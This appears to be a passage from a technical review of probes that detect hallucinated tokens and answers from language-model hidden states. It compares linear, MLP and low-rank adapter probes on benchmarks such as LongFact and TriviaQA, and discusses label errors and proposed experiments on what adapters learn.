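The averaging may also reveal the answer's length. Salehmohamed and colleagues pad short answers with zeros to 96 tokens. If the average includes these zeros, a 12-token answer produces a vector one eighth as large as it otherwise would. Refusals are another possible cue, because LLaMA's response counts as correct when it declines a question that the passage doesn't answer. A head could get those items right by recognising the wording of refusals, without judging any facts.

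More complex heads did not always overfit more. The simplest head scored 0.953 on the training pool and 0.744 on the test set, a difference of 0.21, while the difference for the hierarchical transformer was only 0.04. With 4,096 numbers per answer and about 10,000 answers, even a small MLP can easily memorise training examples. The head with cross-layer attention had a lower test AUROC than the other two transformers.

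The full and hierarchical transformers performed too similarly to rank. In five-fold cross-validation on the training pool, the full transformer scored 0.852 and the hierarchical one 0.849, with standard deviations between folds of 0.005 and 0.009, respectively. On the test set, the hierarchical transformer scored higher.

### From supplied answers to generated ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether their findings on supplied answers carry over to generated text. They used the mean shift from TruthfulQA's supplied answers to score the 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote. The AUROC was 0.477. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.5 on these answers is 0.020, so the result is consistent with guessing.

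They contrast this with an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but that score comes from a full logistic regression. The mean shift is a weaker detector even on supplied answers, scoring 0.815 on TruthfulQA with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The contrast with 0.943 therefore exaggerates the drop, but a fall from around 0.8 to chance is still a complete failure to transfer.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. They trained probes on three tasks that require a model to stay faithful to given information, and annotated both model-generated text and reference text that people had edited to contain hallucinations. Probes trained on the edited text generalised poorly to the generated text. They also generalised poorly from one task to another, so the origin of the text was not the only obstacle.

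One possible reason is that a probe may respond to text the model would never have written, which is why Inoue discarded supplied answers. This cue loses most of its usefulness among the model's own answers, because the model assigned high probability to the false ones too. Similarly, a probe that relies on the frequent denials in TruthfulQA's correct answers could fail to transfer if the model phrases its own correct answers differently.

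A linear head may still work on generated text despite the failed transfer. Lee and colleagues tested a fixed direction from the supplied answers, and a linear probe trained on the generated answers might have found another direction that works. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on generated text and reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 on LongFact, so at least a good part of the signal there is linear.

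### Is the MLP's advantage due to the setting?

Lee and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Liang and Wang to a difference in setting. Their own probes classify whole supplied answers, while Liang and Wang's classify single tokens in freely generated text. The settings differ in both the origin of the text and the size of the labelled unit, and other experiments can partly separate these two factors.

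Singh and Inoue both used generated text with one label per answer. Singh's MLP was never ahead by more than 0.030, and Inoue's scored below a linear method, so generated text alone doesn't seem to give MLPs a large advantage.

Token labels might require a nonlinear probe, because a token counts as hallucinated only if it belongs to an entity and that entity is false. Suppose one direction in the hidden states indicates whether a token is part of an entity, and another indicates falsehood but varies at random on ordinary words. A linear probe can only add the two signals, so an ordinary word with a high falsehood value may score as high as an invented name. An MLP can use the falsehood signal only on entity tokens.

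This would be a real nonlinear advantage, though mainly on ordinary words. It should shrink or disappear when the evaluation covers only entities, as in Obeso and colleagues' method, or when a separate probe finds the entities first. If the MLP's advantage comes from the four-part loss instead, it should shrink when the linear probe is trained with the same loss, whichever tokens are scored. Liang and Wang don't state the baseline's loss, and their setup appears to include adapters, so training choices are currently the more likely explanation for most of their reported gain.

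## Training low-rank adapters together with the probe

Obeso and colleagues compared a linear probe with an adapter probe under more equal conditions than Liang and Wang used for their two heads. Both probes have a linear head at the same layer, 95% of the way through the model, and are trained on the same labels with the same detection loss. On long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, adding adapters to the layers before the head raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894. Obeso and colleagues did not test an MLP, so a nonlinear head on the frozen model might have done as well as the adapters.

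### Training data

The training text came from five models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote 8,000 long answers to prompts from LongFact and LongFact++. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote 2,000 short answers to TriviaQA questions, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,000. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B wrote 2,000 long answers each. Claude labelled the entities in the long answers but occasionally annotated text that wasn't in them, so Obeso and colleagues discarded any entity that didn't match the answer word for word.

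Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers. Training an adapter probe on Llama-3.1-8B took less than two hours on one H100 GPU. The two Llama probes were trained on answers from all five models, so most of their training text came from other models. Each of the other three probes was trained only on its own model's 2,000 answers.

### The loss, applied to "born in 2002"

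The full loss combines a detection loss with a penalty for changing the language model:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

For the linear probe, λ is zero because training leaves the model unchanged. L_probe is the two-part loss given earlier. Its token term is weighted by 1 − ω and gives tokens inside an entity ten times the weight of other tokens. Its span-max term is weighted by ω and uses only the highest token probability in each entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

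If the year in the phrase "born in 2002" is wrong, all four tokens in the phrase ("born", "in", "20" and "02") have the label 1. The table shows made-up probabilities p from a half-trained probe. The last two columns show how strongly the detection loss pushes up each token's score before the sigmoid. For log loss, this is (1 − p) times the token's weight.

| Token | p | Log loss | Push at ω = 0 | Push at ω = 1 |
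|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 0 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 8 | 0 |
| 02 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.3 |

At the start of training, the gradients are largest at "born" and "in", which contain no error. The model computes the hidden state at "born" before it writes the year, so that state can't reflect which year it will write. Obeso and colleagues warn that a loss on every token dilutes the signal and may teach a probe to respond broadly to whole phrases. At ω = 1, the loss depends only on the highest-scoring token, so the probe can keep its scores for "born" and "in" low.

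If the year were correct, the span-max term would lower the probability of "02", the token with the highest probability. Once "02" fell below 0.2, the term would lower "20" instead. The loss is therefore small only when every token in a correct entity has a low probability.

Obeso and colleagues phase in the span-max term because the token term gives denser and more stable feedback early on. As the formula stands, the tenfold weight on the token term delays this shift. For the top token of an entity, the token term has a coefficient of 10(1 − ω) and the span-max term has a coefficient of ω, so the token term has the larger coefficient until ω reaches 10/11, or about 0.91.

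The tenfold weight keeps ordinary words from dominating the loss. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and 100 of them belong to entities, the entity tokens have a total weight of 1,000 and the other tokens 900. As ω approaches 1, ordinary words stop contributing to the loss. This has little effect on a test that scores only entities, but it could cause false alarms when a probe monitors every token.

The penalty L_reg comes in two versions. One is the usual next-token prediction loss, which rewards the altered model for still predicting text well. The other is the KL divergence between the altered model's next-token probabilities q and the original model's probabilities p, averaged over positions:

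KL = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Obeso and colleagues used the next-token loss with λ = 0.01 for most of their experiments.

### Gains over the linear probe

The table gives the results for the two Llama models, with the linear probe first and the adapter probe second.

| Test set | AUROC, 8B | R@0.1, 8B | AUROC, 70B | R@0.1, 70B |
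|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 / 0.894 | 0.588 / 0.680 | 0.867 / 0.905 | 0.645 / 0.723 |
| LongFact++ | 0.868 / 0.904 | 0.621 / 0.705 | 0.894 / 0.927 | 0.697 / 0.779 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 / 0.896 | 0.584 / 0.680 | 0.873 / 0.906 | 0.648 / 0.712 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 / 0.965 | 0.765 / 0.906 | 0.948 / 0.983 | 0.859 / 0.949 |
| MATH | 0.845 / 0.885 | 0.574 / 0.691 | 0.864 / 0.875 | 0.688 / 0.648 |

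Most of the AUROC gains lie between 0.03 and 0.05, many times larger than the differences between linear and MLP probes on supplied answers. The gains are as large on HealthBench as on LongFact. The training data contained no HealthBench answers, so memorising it could not produce the gains on HealthBench.

The other three models show the same pattern with far less data. On LongFact, the adapters raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.873 for Gemma, from 0.838 to 0.895 for Qwen and from 0.848 to 0.889 for Mistral. Although an adapter probe has tens of millions of parameters and was trained on only 2,000 answers, overfitting is probably limited because each answer contains many labelled entities and the adapters start from a model that already works.

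On MATH with the 70B model, the exception noted earlier, AUROC rises slightly but R@0.1 falls. Neither change is strong evidence of a real difference, because the test set has only 500 problems. If half the solutions were wrong, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.016 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, and the fall in R@0.1 would amount to ten solutions.

### The cost to the language model

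Obeso and colleagues measured how much the adapters change Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the KL divergence from the original model, tested the altered model on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and had GPT-4.1 choose between the two models' answers to difficult prompts. An altered model as good as the original should win half of these comparisons.

| Configuration | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
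|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

For example, if the original model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a KL divergence of 0.105 corresponds to changing them to about 81% and 19%, and one of 0.005 to about 65% and 35%.

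Without a penalty, the model loses 7.5 points on MMLU and wins only about a third of the comparisons. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 repairs both and lowers AUROC by only 0.004, which keeps 90% of the gain over the linear probe. Most of the damage to the model was therefore unnecessary for detection. The main results come from probes with the weak next-token penalty, and the altered model behind the AUROC of 0.894 wins only 34.4% of comparisons. For generating text with the adapters switched on, the more relevant AUROC is the 0.890 obtained with the KL penalty.

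The next-token penalty works less predictably. Raising its λ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence from 0.050 to 0.061. This penalty falls as the model gets better at predicting the training text, so the model can lower it by overfitting to that text and moving further from the original.

The 52.8% win rate probably doesn't mean that the adapters improved the model. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.9999, the detection loss has almost no influence and the model should be nearly the same as the original, yet it won only 46.3% of its comparisons. The reported 90% interval for that figure ends at 48.8%, below the 50% expected from identical models. But the interval comes from resampling the comparisons and leaves out variation between training runs, so differences of a few points either way may be noise.

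### Running the adapters during generation or afterwards

There are two ways to use a trained adapter probe. The adapters can stay on while the model generates text, which scores each token with almost no extra computation but also influences the output. Alternatively, the original model can generate the text, and the adapted model can then process it in a second pass. This leaves the output unchanged but takes more computation. The second pass can stop at the probe's layer, but it can't reuse the hidden states from the first pass, because the adapters change them from the earliest layers onwards.

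The AUROC values in the tables apply to the second method, because Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on text from the original model. With the adapters on, the model may make different mistakes, which may be easier or harder for the probe to detect. A small KL divergence makes a large difference less likely.

Obeso and colleagues ran one experiment with monitoring during generation, using probes trained with the KL penalty at λ = 0.5. The models answered factual questions from SimpleQA, and the system replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With monitoring, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 9.6%. Obeso and colleagues consider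 this trade-off impractical for ordinary use.

### Changes in expressed uncertainty

Some adapted models also became more cautious without any monitoring. The original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee. The adapted version also gave a wrong answer but added that it could not confirm it. Asked to solve the anagram "O UGLY NINE", the original answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which does not fit the letters, and the adapted version wrote that it couldn't solve it. An adapted Llama-3.1-8B listed studies on collagen and then wrote in its references that it had been unable to find them.

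Obeso and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They saw the change only with a weak penalty and with the head at the last layer, instead of the usual 95% of the model's depth. The last hidden state directly determines the next word, so training it to signal hallucination might also affect the model's wording.

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) measured a similar effect on a larger scale in *RAGognizer*. They trained adapters together with a three-layer MLP head at the model's middle layer, giving equal weight to hallucination detection and next-token prediction. Their questions are about facts that appeared on Wikipedia after the models were trained, and each prompt includes retrieved passages. Half of the prompts lack the passage with the answer, so the model should decline to answer them.

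Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Much of the drop came from its refusal rate rising from 23% to 45%, close to the ideal of 50%. But its hallucination rate also fell from 43.0% to 15.5% on questions that could be answered from the passages. Qwen3-4B already declined 45% of the time, and its hallucination rate fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on reference answers alone, with no detection head, left its hallucination rate at 43.8%. Ridder and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement from joint training to the detection loss. However, the detection loss needs responses with hallucination labels, so the runs with and without it seem to have used different text as well as different losses. Training on the labelled responses without the detection loss would separate the effect of the text from that of the loss.

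The adapters also made hallucinated tokens easier to detect. For Llama-2-7B, AUROC on the middle layer's hidden states rose from 0.789 to 0.896. If both numbers come from the same type of MLP head, the adapters added about 0.11 even though the head could already draw nonlinear boundaries. Again, preserving the model's ability to write lowered AUROC only slightly. For Qwen3-4B, AUROC was 0.927 with joint training and 0.931 with the output layer removed and training only for detection. The KL penalty lowered AUROC by the same amount, 0.004, for Llama-3.1-8B.

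Ridder and colleagues also tested an adapter probe like those Obeso and colleagues trained, with a KL penalty of 0.05. On questions with retrieved passages, it reached token-level AUROCs of 0.701 on RAGTruth and 0.700 on their own dataset, while their jointly trained model scored 0.903 and 0.933. The adapter probe had learned from errors about the world, and an answer can contradict a passage without containing an invented entity.

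For whole answers, the order reversed on HaluEval (0.949 against 0.904). Each answer's score is the highest of its token scores, and HaluEval's hallucinated answers are about five times as long as its correct ones, so length may have raised both numbers.

### Label errors limit every head

The audit of Claude's labels described earlier helps explain why no probe gets close to a perfect score on long answers. Missed errors and false flags have different effects. Claude correctly labelled every passage it marked that contained a planted error, so the 175 planted errors it missed were ones it had not marked at all. In training, the tokens of a missed error are treated like ordinary words and get a label of 0 and a weight of 1 instead of 10, which limits the damage. In the test set, missed errors aren't counted.

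False flags do lower the measured score. Suppose Claude marks 1,000 entities, of which 300 are really hallucinated, and labels all 300 correctly. At the audit's rate of 15.8%, it also flags 111 of the 700 correct ones. A detector that always ranks hallucinated entities above correct ones, but can't tell which correct ones Claude flagged, has an AUROC of

(300 × 1 + 111 × 0.5) / 411 = 0.865

Its R@0.1 is 0.76, because it catches all 300 real hallucinations and about 11 of the 111 false flags. The best R@0.1 on LongFact is 0.72, which isn't far below that.

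The adapter probes reach an AUROC of around 0.9 on LongFact, which is higher than 0.865, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for the real data. More than 30% of the entities may be hallucinated, or Claude may make fewer false flags on ordinary answers than on the rewritten Wikipedia passages in the audit. The probes may also have learned some of Claude's habits, such as treating obscure claims as undecidable, which Claude's instructions encouraged.

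Adapters may be better than a linear head at learning such habits, but this can't explain their whole advantage. The TriviaQA and MATH labels come from known answers instead of web searches, and the adapters still added 0.047 and 0.040 for Llama-3.1-8B. Better labels also raise the scores. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the same probes' AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model.

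### The missing baselines

Obeso and colleagues placed both heads at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, which may be too late for a linear probe. Aiersilan found that the signal in the same model peaks near layer 14 on TruthfulQA, though that study used supplied answers and an MLP probe. Ridder and colleagues also found that hallucinated and correct tokens are easiest to separate at intermediate layers.

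An adapter probe works better at a late layer because the adapters can change more of the model before the head. When Ridder and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only for detection, moving the head from the middle to the last layer raised AUROC slightly, from 0.931 to 0.937. Using the same layer for linear and adapter probes can therefore favor one of them. A linear probe at its own best layer would probably reduce the adapters' lead of 0.04 on LongFact, but the published results don't show by how much.

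An MLP on the frozen hidden states is the other missing baseline. Liang and Wang trained one at the same depth with the same kind of labels, but their results can't be compared directly with those of Obeso and colleagues. On LongFact with Qwen2.5-7B, even Liang and Wang's linear probe has a higher R@0.1 (0.689) than the adapter probe of Obeso and colleagues (0.665), probably because Liang and Wang score tokens instead of entities.

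One result weakly suggests that an MLP might help. On Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simple measure of uncertainty, had a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.938 against 0.918). Entropy is a nonlinear function of the model's last hidden state, so the linear probe may have missed information about uncertainty that a nonlinear one could have used. With the 70B model, though, the linear probe was far better than entropy (0.948 against 0.842).

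A head with its own attention would be an even stronger baseline, since it could combine the hidden states of several tokens without changing the model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes such heads for hallucinated entities, including a small transformer that processes the tokens in order. Comparing one with an adapter probe would show whether the adapters' advantage comes from collecting information across tokens.

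### Training the input instead of the weights

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested a smaller change. A language model first converts each input token into a vector, its embedding. They insert a few extra vectors p₁, …, p_M into this sequence and train them together with a linear head. The model's weights are frozen, but later tokens can attend to the extra vectors, so the hidden state that the head reads changes anyway:

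p = σ(w·h̃ + b)

Here h̃ is the hidden state that the frozen model computes from the extended input. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, five extra vectors and the head together have 24,577 parameters. The rank-16 adapter probe for Llama-3.1-8B described earlier has about 1,600 times as many. Li and colleagues used the same idea with GPT-2 and part-of-speech tags, but without a separate head.

Three Qwen3 models answered questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams), and each answer had one label. The table lists AUROC for the linear probe first, then for the prompt embedding probe.

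| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 / 0.793 | 0.821 / 0.879 | 0.514 / 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 / 0.856 | 0.776 / 0.839 | 0.700 / 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 / 0.868 | 0.704 / 0.783 | 0.737 / 0.838 |

The gains range from 0.005 to 0.113, and in eight of the nine cases the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Unlike the adapter study, this study uses the linear probe's best layer, chosen on validation data. The best layers are typically between the middle and the end of the model. For Qwen3-8B, the median was layer 25 of 36.

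But Mrykhin and Malykh kept the linear probe's L2 penalty at scikit-learn's default of C = 1.0, which had given Rathmayr and colleagues such poor results. When Rathmayr and colleagues tuned C, Llama-3.1-8B improved much more than their smallest model. The gains from prompt embeddings on TriviaQA also grow with model size, from 0.027 to 0.113.

The linear probe's scores also suggest overfitting, since they fall on TriviaQA and GSM8K as the model gets larger. The hidden states grow from 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 5,120 in Qwen3-32B, the largest, while the number of training answers stays the same. By Cover's formula, a linear head on Qwen3-32B can fit about 99% of possible labellings of the 10,000 TriviaQA training answers and practically all labellings of the 6,473 from GSM8K. On Qwen3-0.6B, it can fit almost none for either dataset. Larger models may also make errors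 that are harder to detect, but the prompt embedding probe improved with model size on TriviaQA. Tuning C could plausibly remove much of the reported gain.

The same weakness may explain why, when Mrykhin and Malykh used prompt embeddings before the model had written its answer, in eight of nine cases the probe still beat a linear probe applied to the finished answer. Either the question alone largely determines whether the model will fail, or the linear baseline makes poor use of the answer.

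The method is also much slower to train than a linear probe on stored hidden states, because every training step runs the whole language model. Training five extra vectors took about 85 minutes of GPU time for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and training on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B took about 27 hours.

The gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of question. Mrykhin and Malykh trained both probes on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. Prompt embeddings did better than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.625 against 0.549), about the same on MedQA (0.527 against 0.512) and worse on GSM8K (0.516 against 0.568).

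## Whether adapters read the model's knowledge or learn a new classifier

Adapters change the hidden state that the head reads, so an adapter probe's higher score doesn't show what the original hidden state contained. At least three explanations fit the AUROC gain of 0.03 to 0.05 that Obeso and colleagues found in most of their comparisons.

Suppose a language model writes that a minor painter was born in 1868, when the correct year is 1867. The model's weights may already store the correct year, and the adapters may let a linear head detect the conflict. In that case the gain comes from existing knowledge. The adapters may instead have learned a general sign of error, such as that exact years in the lives of minor painters are often wrong. Or they may have learned a new fact from a training answer that gave 1868 for the same painter and that Claude had labelled as hallucinated.

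A model's weights can store a fact that is missing from the frozen model's hidden state at a given token. After writing "1868", for example, the model has to predict the next word, and checking the year may not help with that, so the original model may not retrieve the fact at that token. Adapters in the earlier layers could make the model retrieve it.

A detector that relies on existing knowledge should work on any painter the model knows about, while one that relies on signs of error would also flag correct years for minor painters. Existing knowledge, signs of error and new facts may all contribute to the same score.

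### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues added a head to Anthropic's language models and fine-tuned the whole model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the training target.

After training only on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic. It did much worse on Python programming (0.687) and on LAMBADA, a story-completion test (0.606). Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA to the training data raised the Python score to 0.881 and the LAMBADA score to 0.853. So part of what the model had learned from trivia carried over, but much of the performance on other tasks required labels from those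 tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues recognised that the model might only learn how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability that were pretrained on different data. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, which a general sense of difficulty would not explain.

Later work found that a frozen model already contains some of this information. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the question but before the answer began. Probes trained on trivia also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on other sets of factual questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This supports the view that probes read knowledge the model already has, although question difficulty could again explain part of the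 result.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that Llama3-70B was no better than Qwen2.5-72B at predicting Llama's own success. They trained adapters in both models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly, and report accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. But Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that models lack knowledge of their own abilities.

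The result was clearer when the predictors were also given the answers, with Qwen better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater factual knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU. A detector's performance may therefore depend on its model's factual knowledge, even if the model has no advantage in judging its own answers.

### Training on swapped answers

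*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct. The first trained a small neural network on the last layer of a frozen model. The second used the same kind of network but added rank-8 adapters to the model. The third also used adapters, but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct. The training data were about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks.

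On MMLU questions without answer choices, the adapters with the worded question did best and the frozen network did poorly. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good performance requires training through the model, but their frozen network used only the last layer. Rathmayr and colleagues found that using the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the AUROC of linear probes on RAGTruth by 0.054 to 0.078, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

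In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels. A predictor can learn from this data which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, but not how to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Adapters trained this way did about as well as the frozen network and clearly worse than adapters trained on the original answers.

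In this experiment, the adapters' gain over the frozen network therefore came from the answers and how they relate to the questions. The frozen network may have learned little more than question difficulty. Classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the text, did about as well.

This rules out question difficulty as the full explanation, but the wording of the real answers may also contain signs of error. To separate wording from content, Xiao and colleagues trained predictors on the question alone, on the question with the chosen answer letter, and on the question with the full written response. Accuracy was higher with the answer letter than with the question alone, and highest with the full response.

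Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for predictors trained on one model's answers and by 7 for a predictor trained on eight models' answers. A single letter has no style, so most of this gain probably came from judging whether the chosen answer was true. The further gain from the full response suggests that wording matters too. Adapters probably use both existing knowledge and signs of error, at least on exam questions.

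### Text from other models

If an adapter probe relied on a model's own uncertainty while writing, it should do much worse on another model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested every probe on all five models' answers. AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own text. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's own changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

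They conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. But the adapters may still use the model's knowledge, since a model that knows the painter's year of birth can check it in anyone's text. Signs of error would also transfer between models if they make similar mistakes. Memorised facts would transfer too, because all five models answered prompts from the same collection.

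The size of the probed model is a better clue to whether the detector uses that model's knowledge. Probes on larger models detected hallucinations better in every model's text, and all probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one doesn't know and therefore can't confirm. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models wrote them.

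However, Obeso and colleagues point out that larger models also have larger adapters. With the same rank and choice of matrices, adapters for Llama-3.3-70B have about five times as many parameters as those for Llama-3.1-8B. The better scores could come from this extra capacity instead of extra knowledge.

Two comparisons between models of similar size largely avoid this problem. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B itself was. Qwen2.5-72B has a similar advantage over Llama3-70B. Adapter size can't explain much of either difference, so both are evidence that adapters read knowledge the model already has. However, the models may also differ in how easily they learn signs of error.

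### A linear head on a frozen observer

Rathmayr and colleagues used linear probes trained on RAGTruth to show that a detector can judge other models' text without adapters. Each probe uses the hidden states of a frozen "observer" model as it processes the source passages, the question and another model's answer. Six models wrote the answers, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public.

All six models had also contributed training answers, so Rathmayr and colleagues refitted the probes with one model's answers left out. In the strictest version, no test prompt appeared in the training data either. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and they estimate that leaving a model out lowers it by at most about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues' adapter probes also lose little performance on other models' text, but this is no evidence that the adapters learned a new classifier, since a linear head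 on a frozen model can transfer just as well.

But an observer only has to compare the answer with the passages in its prompt, while Obeso and colleagues' probes judge facts that the prompt doesn't contain. This may explain why size mattered so little for the observers: a 14-billion-parameter model scored only 0.015 higher than a 3-billion-parameter one. The observer results can't show whether a frozen hidden state contains a fact such as a minor painter's year of birth. Repeating the five-model test with linear probes would show whether the probes transfer equally well when the facts have to come from the model.

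A linear head on a frozen model can also learn cues that correlate with errors. In the test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers and 55.8% of Mistral-7B's contained hallucinations, so a probe could gain by recognising which model wrote the text. The best probe's AUROC was 0.894 on all answers together but averaged 0.857 within each model's answers. Answer length alone predicts hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.664. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so most of its performance doesn't come from length.

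### Adapters trained to answer in words

If adapters could learn to detect errors from any set of labels, it shouldn't matter much whether the result comes from a linear head or from the model's next word. Obeso and colleagues tried using the next word by quoting a sentence from the model's own response and asking the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences whose labelled entities were all correct or all hallucinated.

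Prompting without training gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training adapters to give the right "Yes" or "No", with 10,000 balanced examples for the long answers, improved on prompting only marginally. Adding trainable parameters and labels is evidently not enough to produce a good detector.

The training signal was also much weaker than an adapter probe's. Each example has one yes-or-no label, which the model has to connect to a sentence somewhere in a long conversation. An adapter probe gets a label at every token, including those in the error. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or examples with written reasoning might have worked better.

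Answering in words was the best method in Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, so it isn't always an obstacle. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a yes-or-no predictor with adapters in Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.857 on Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU answers, versus 0.807 for a yes-or-no question without training. Both studies tested judgments of a whole response to one question, so the difficulty may lie in judging one sentence of a long text.

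A model that answers a question badly can still have the information in its hidden states, where a simple classifier can read it. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observers whether any part of an answer lacked support in the passages. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below that of a linear probe on the same model. The researchers tried only one prompt, and a score below 0.5 suggests that the prompt suited some models badly. The failed fine-tuning experiment is therefore evidence against a simple capacity explanation, but it doesn't show that successful adapter probes rely on existing knowledge.

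### Facts learned from the labels

The adapters could have learned some new facts from Obeso and colleagues' training data. LongFact++ contains about 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics. They removed the test prompts from the training pool, but other questions on the same topics could remain, and the answers to those questions could mention the same people, dates or publications.

The adapters' advantage was just as large on HealthBench. It should have been smaller there if it depended on such overlap, although some medical facts may occur in both collections. Llama-3.1-8B also gained about as much on MATH, where the problems have no biographies or citations to memorise.

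Other studies suggest that predictors learn few facts from the labels. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000 for predicting correctness on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. A thousand labels can't supply many of the facts that the exam requires. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on eight models' MMLU answers and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself.

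Even without adapters, part of what a probe learns seems specific to the kind of text it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they used. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. If the probes only read a stored representation of whether a fact is true, the type of training text should matter less.

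However, differences in error rate between types of entity can't explain the results. Obeso and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, and both linear and adapter probes scored about equally well on each. Knowing that dates are wrong more often than places doesn't help a probe tell right dates from wrong ones. A probe could still use subtler signs, such as the obscurity of a name or an unusual degree of detail.

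The evidence suggests that the adapters use both the model's existing knowledge and signs of error, and rely little on new facts. It does not show how much each contributes to their advantage over a linear probe.

### Three proposed experiments

Each explanation has one proposed experiment below. All of the experiments measure the adapter probe's AUROC minus that of a well-regularised linear probe at its own best layer.

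To test whether adapters use a model's existing knowledge, a researcher could train matching adapters in two copies of the same model, only one of which has learned the relevant facts. The researcher would first train each copy on biographies of a different group of invented people. A third model, trained only briefly on the first group's biographies so that it gets some details right and others wrong, would then generate answers about those people. For each copy, the researcher would train a linear probe and an adapter probe on labelled answers about half of those people and test them on answers about the other half.

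If the adapters use knowledge the model already has, they should help in the copy trained on text about these people but hardly at all in the other. If they learn signs of error instead, they should help about equally in both. The two copies have the same number of adapter parameters, so this design avoids the problem with comparing large and small detectors.

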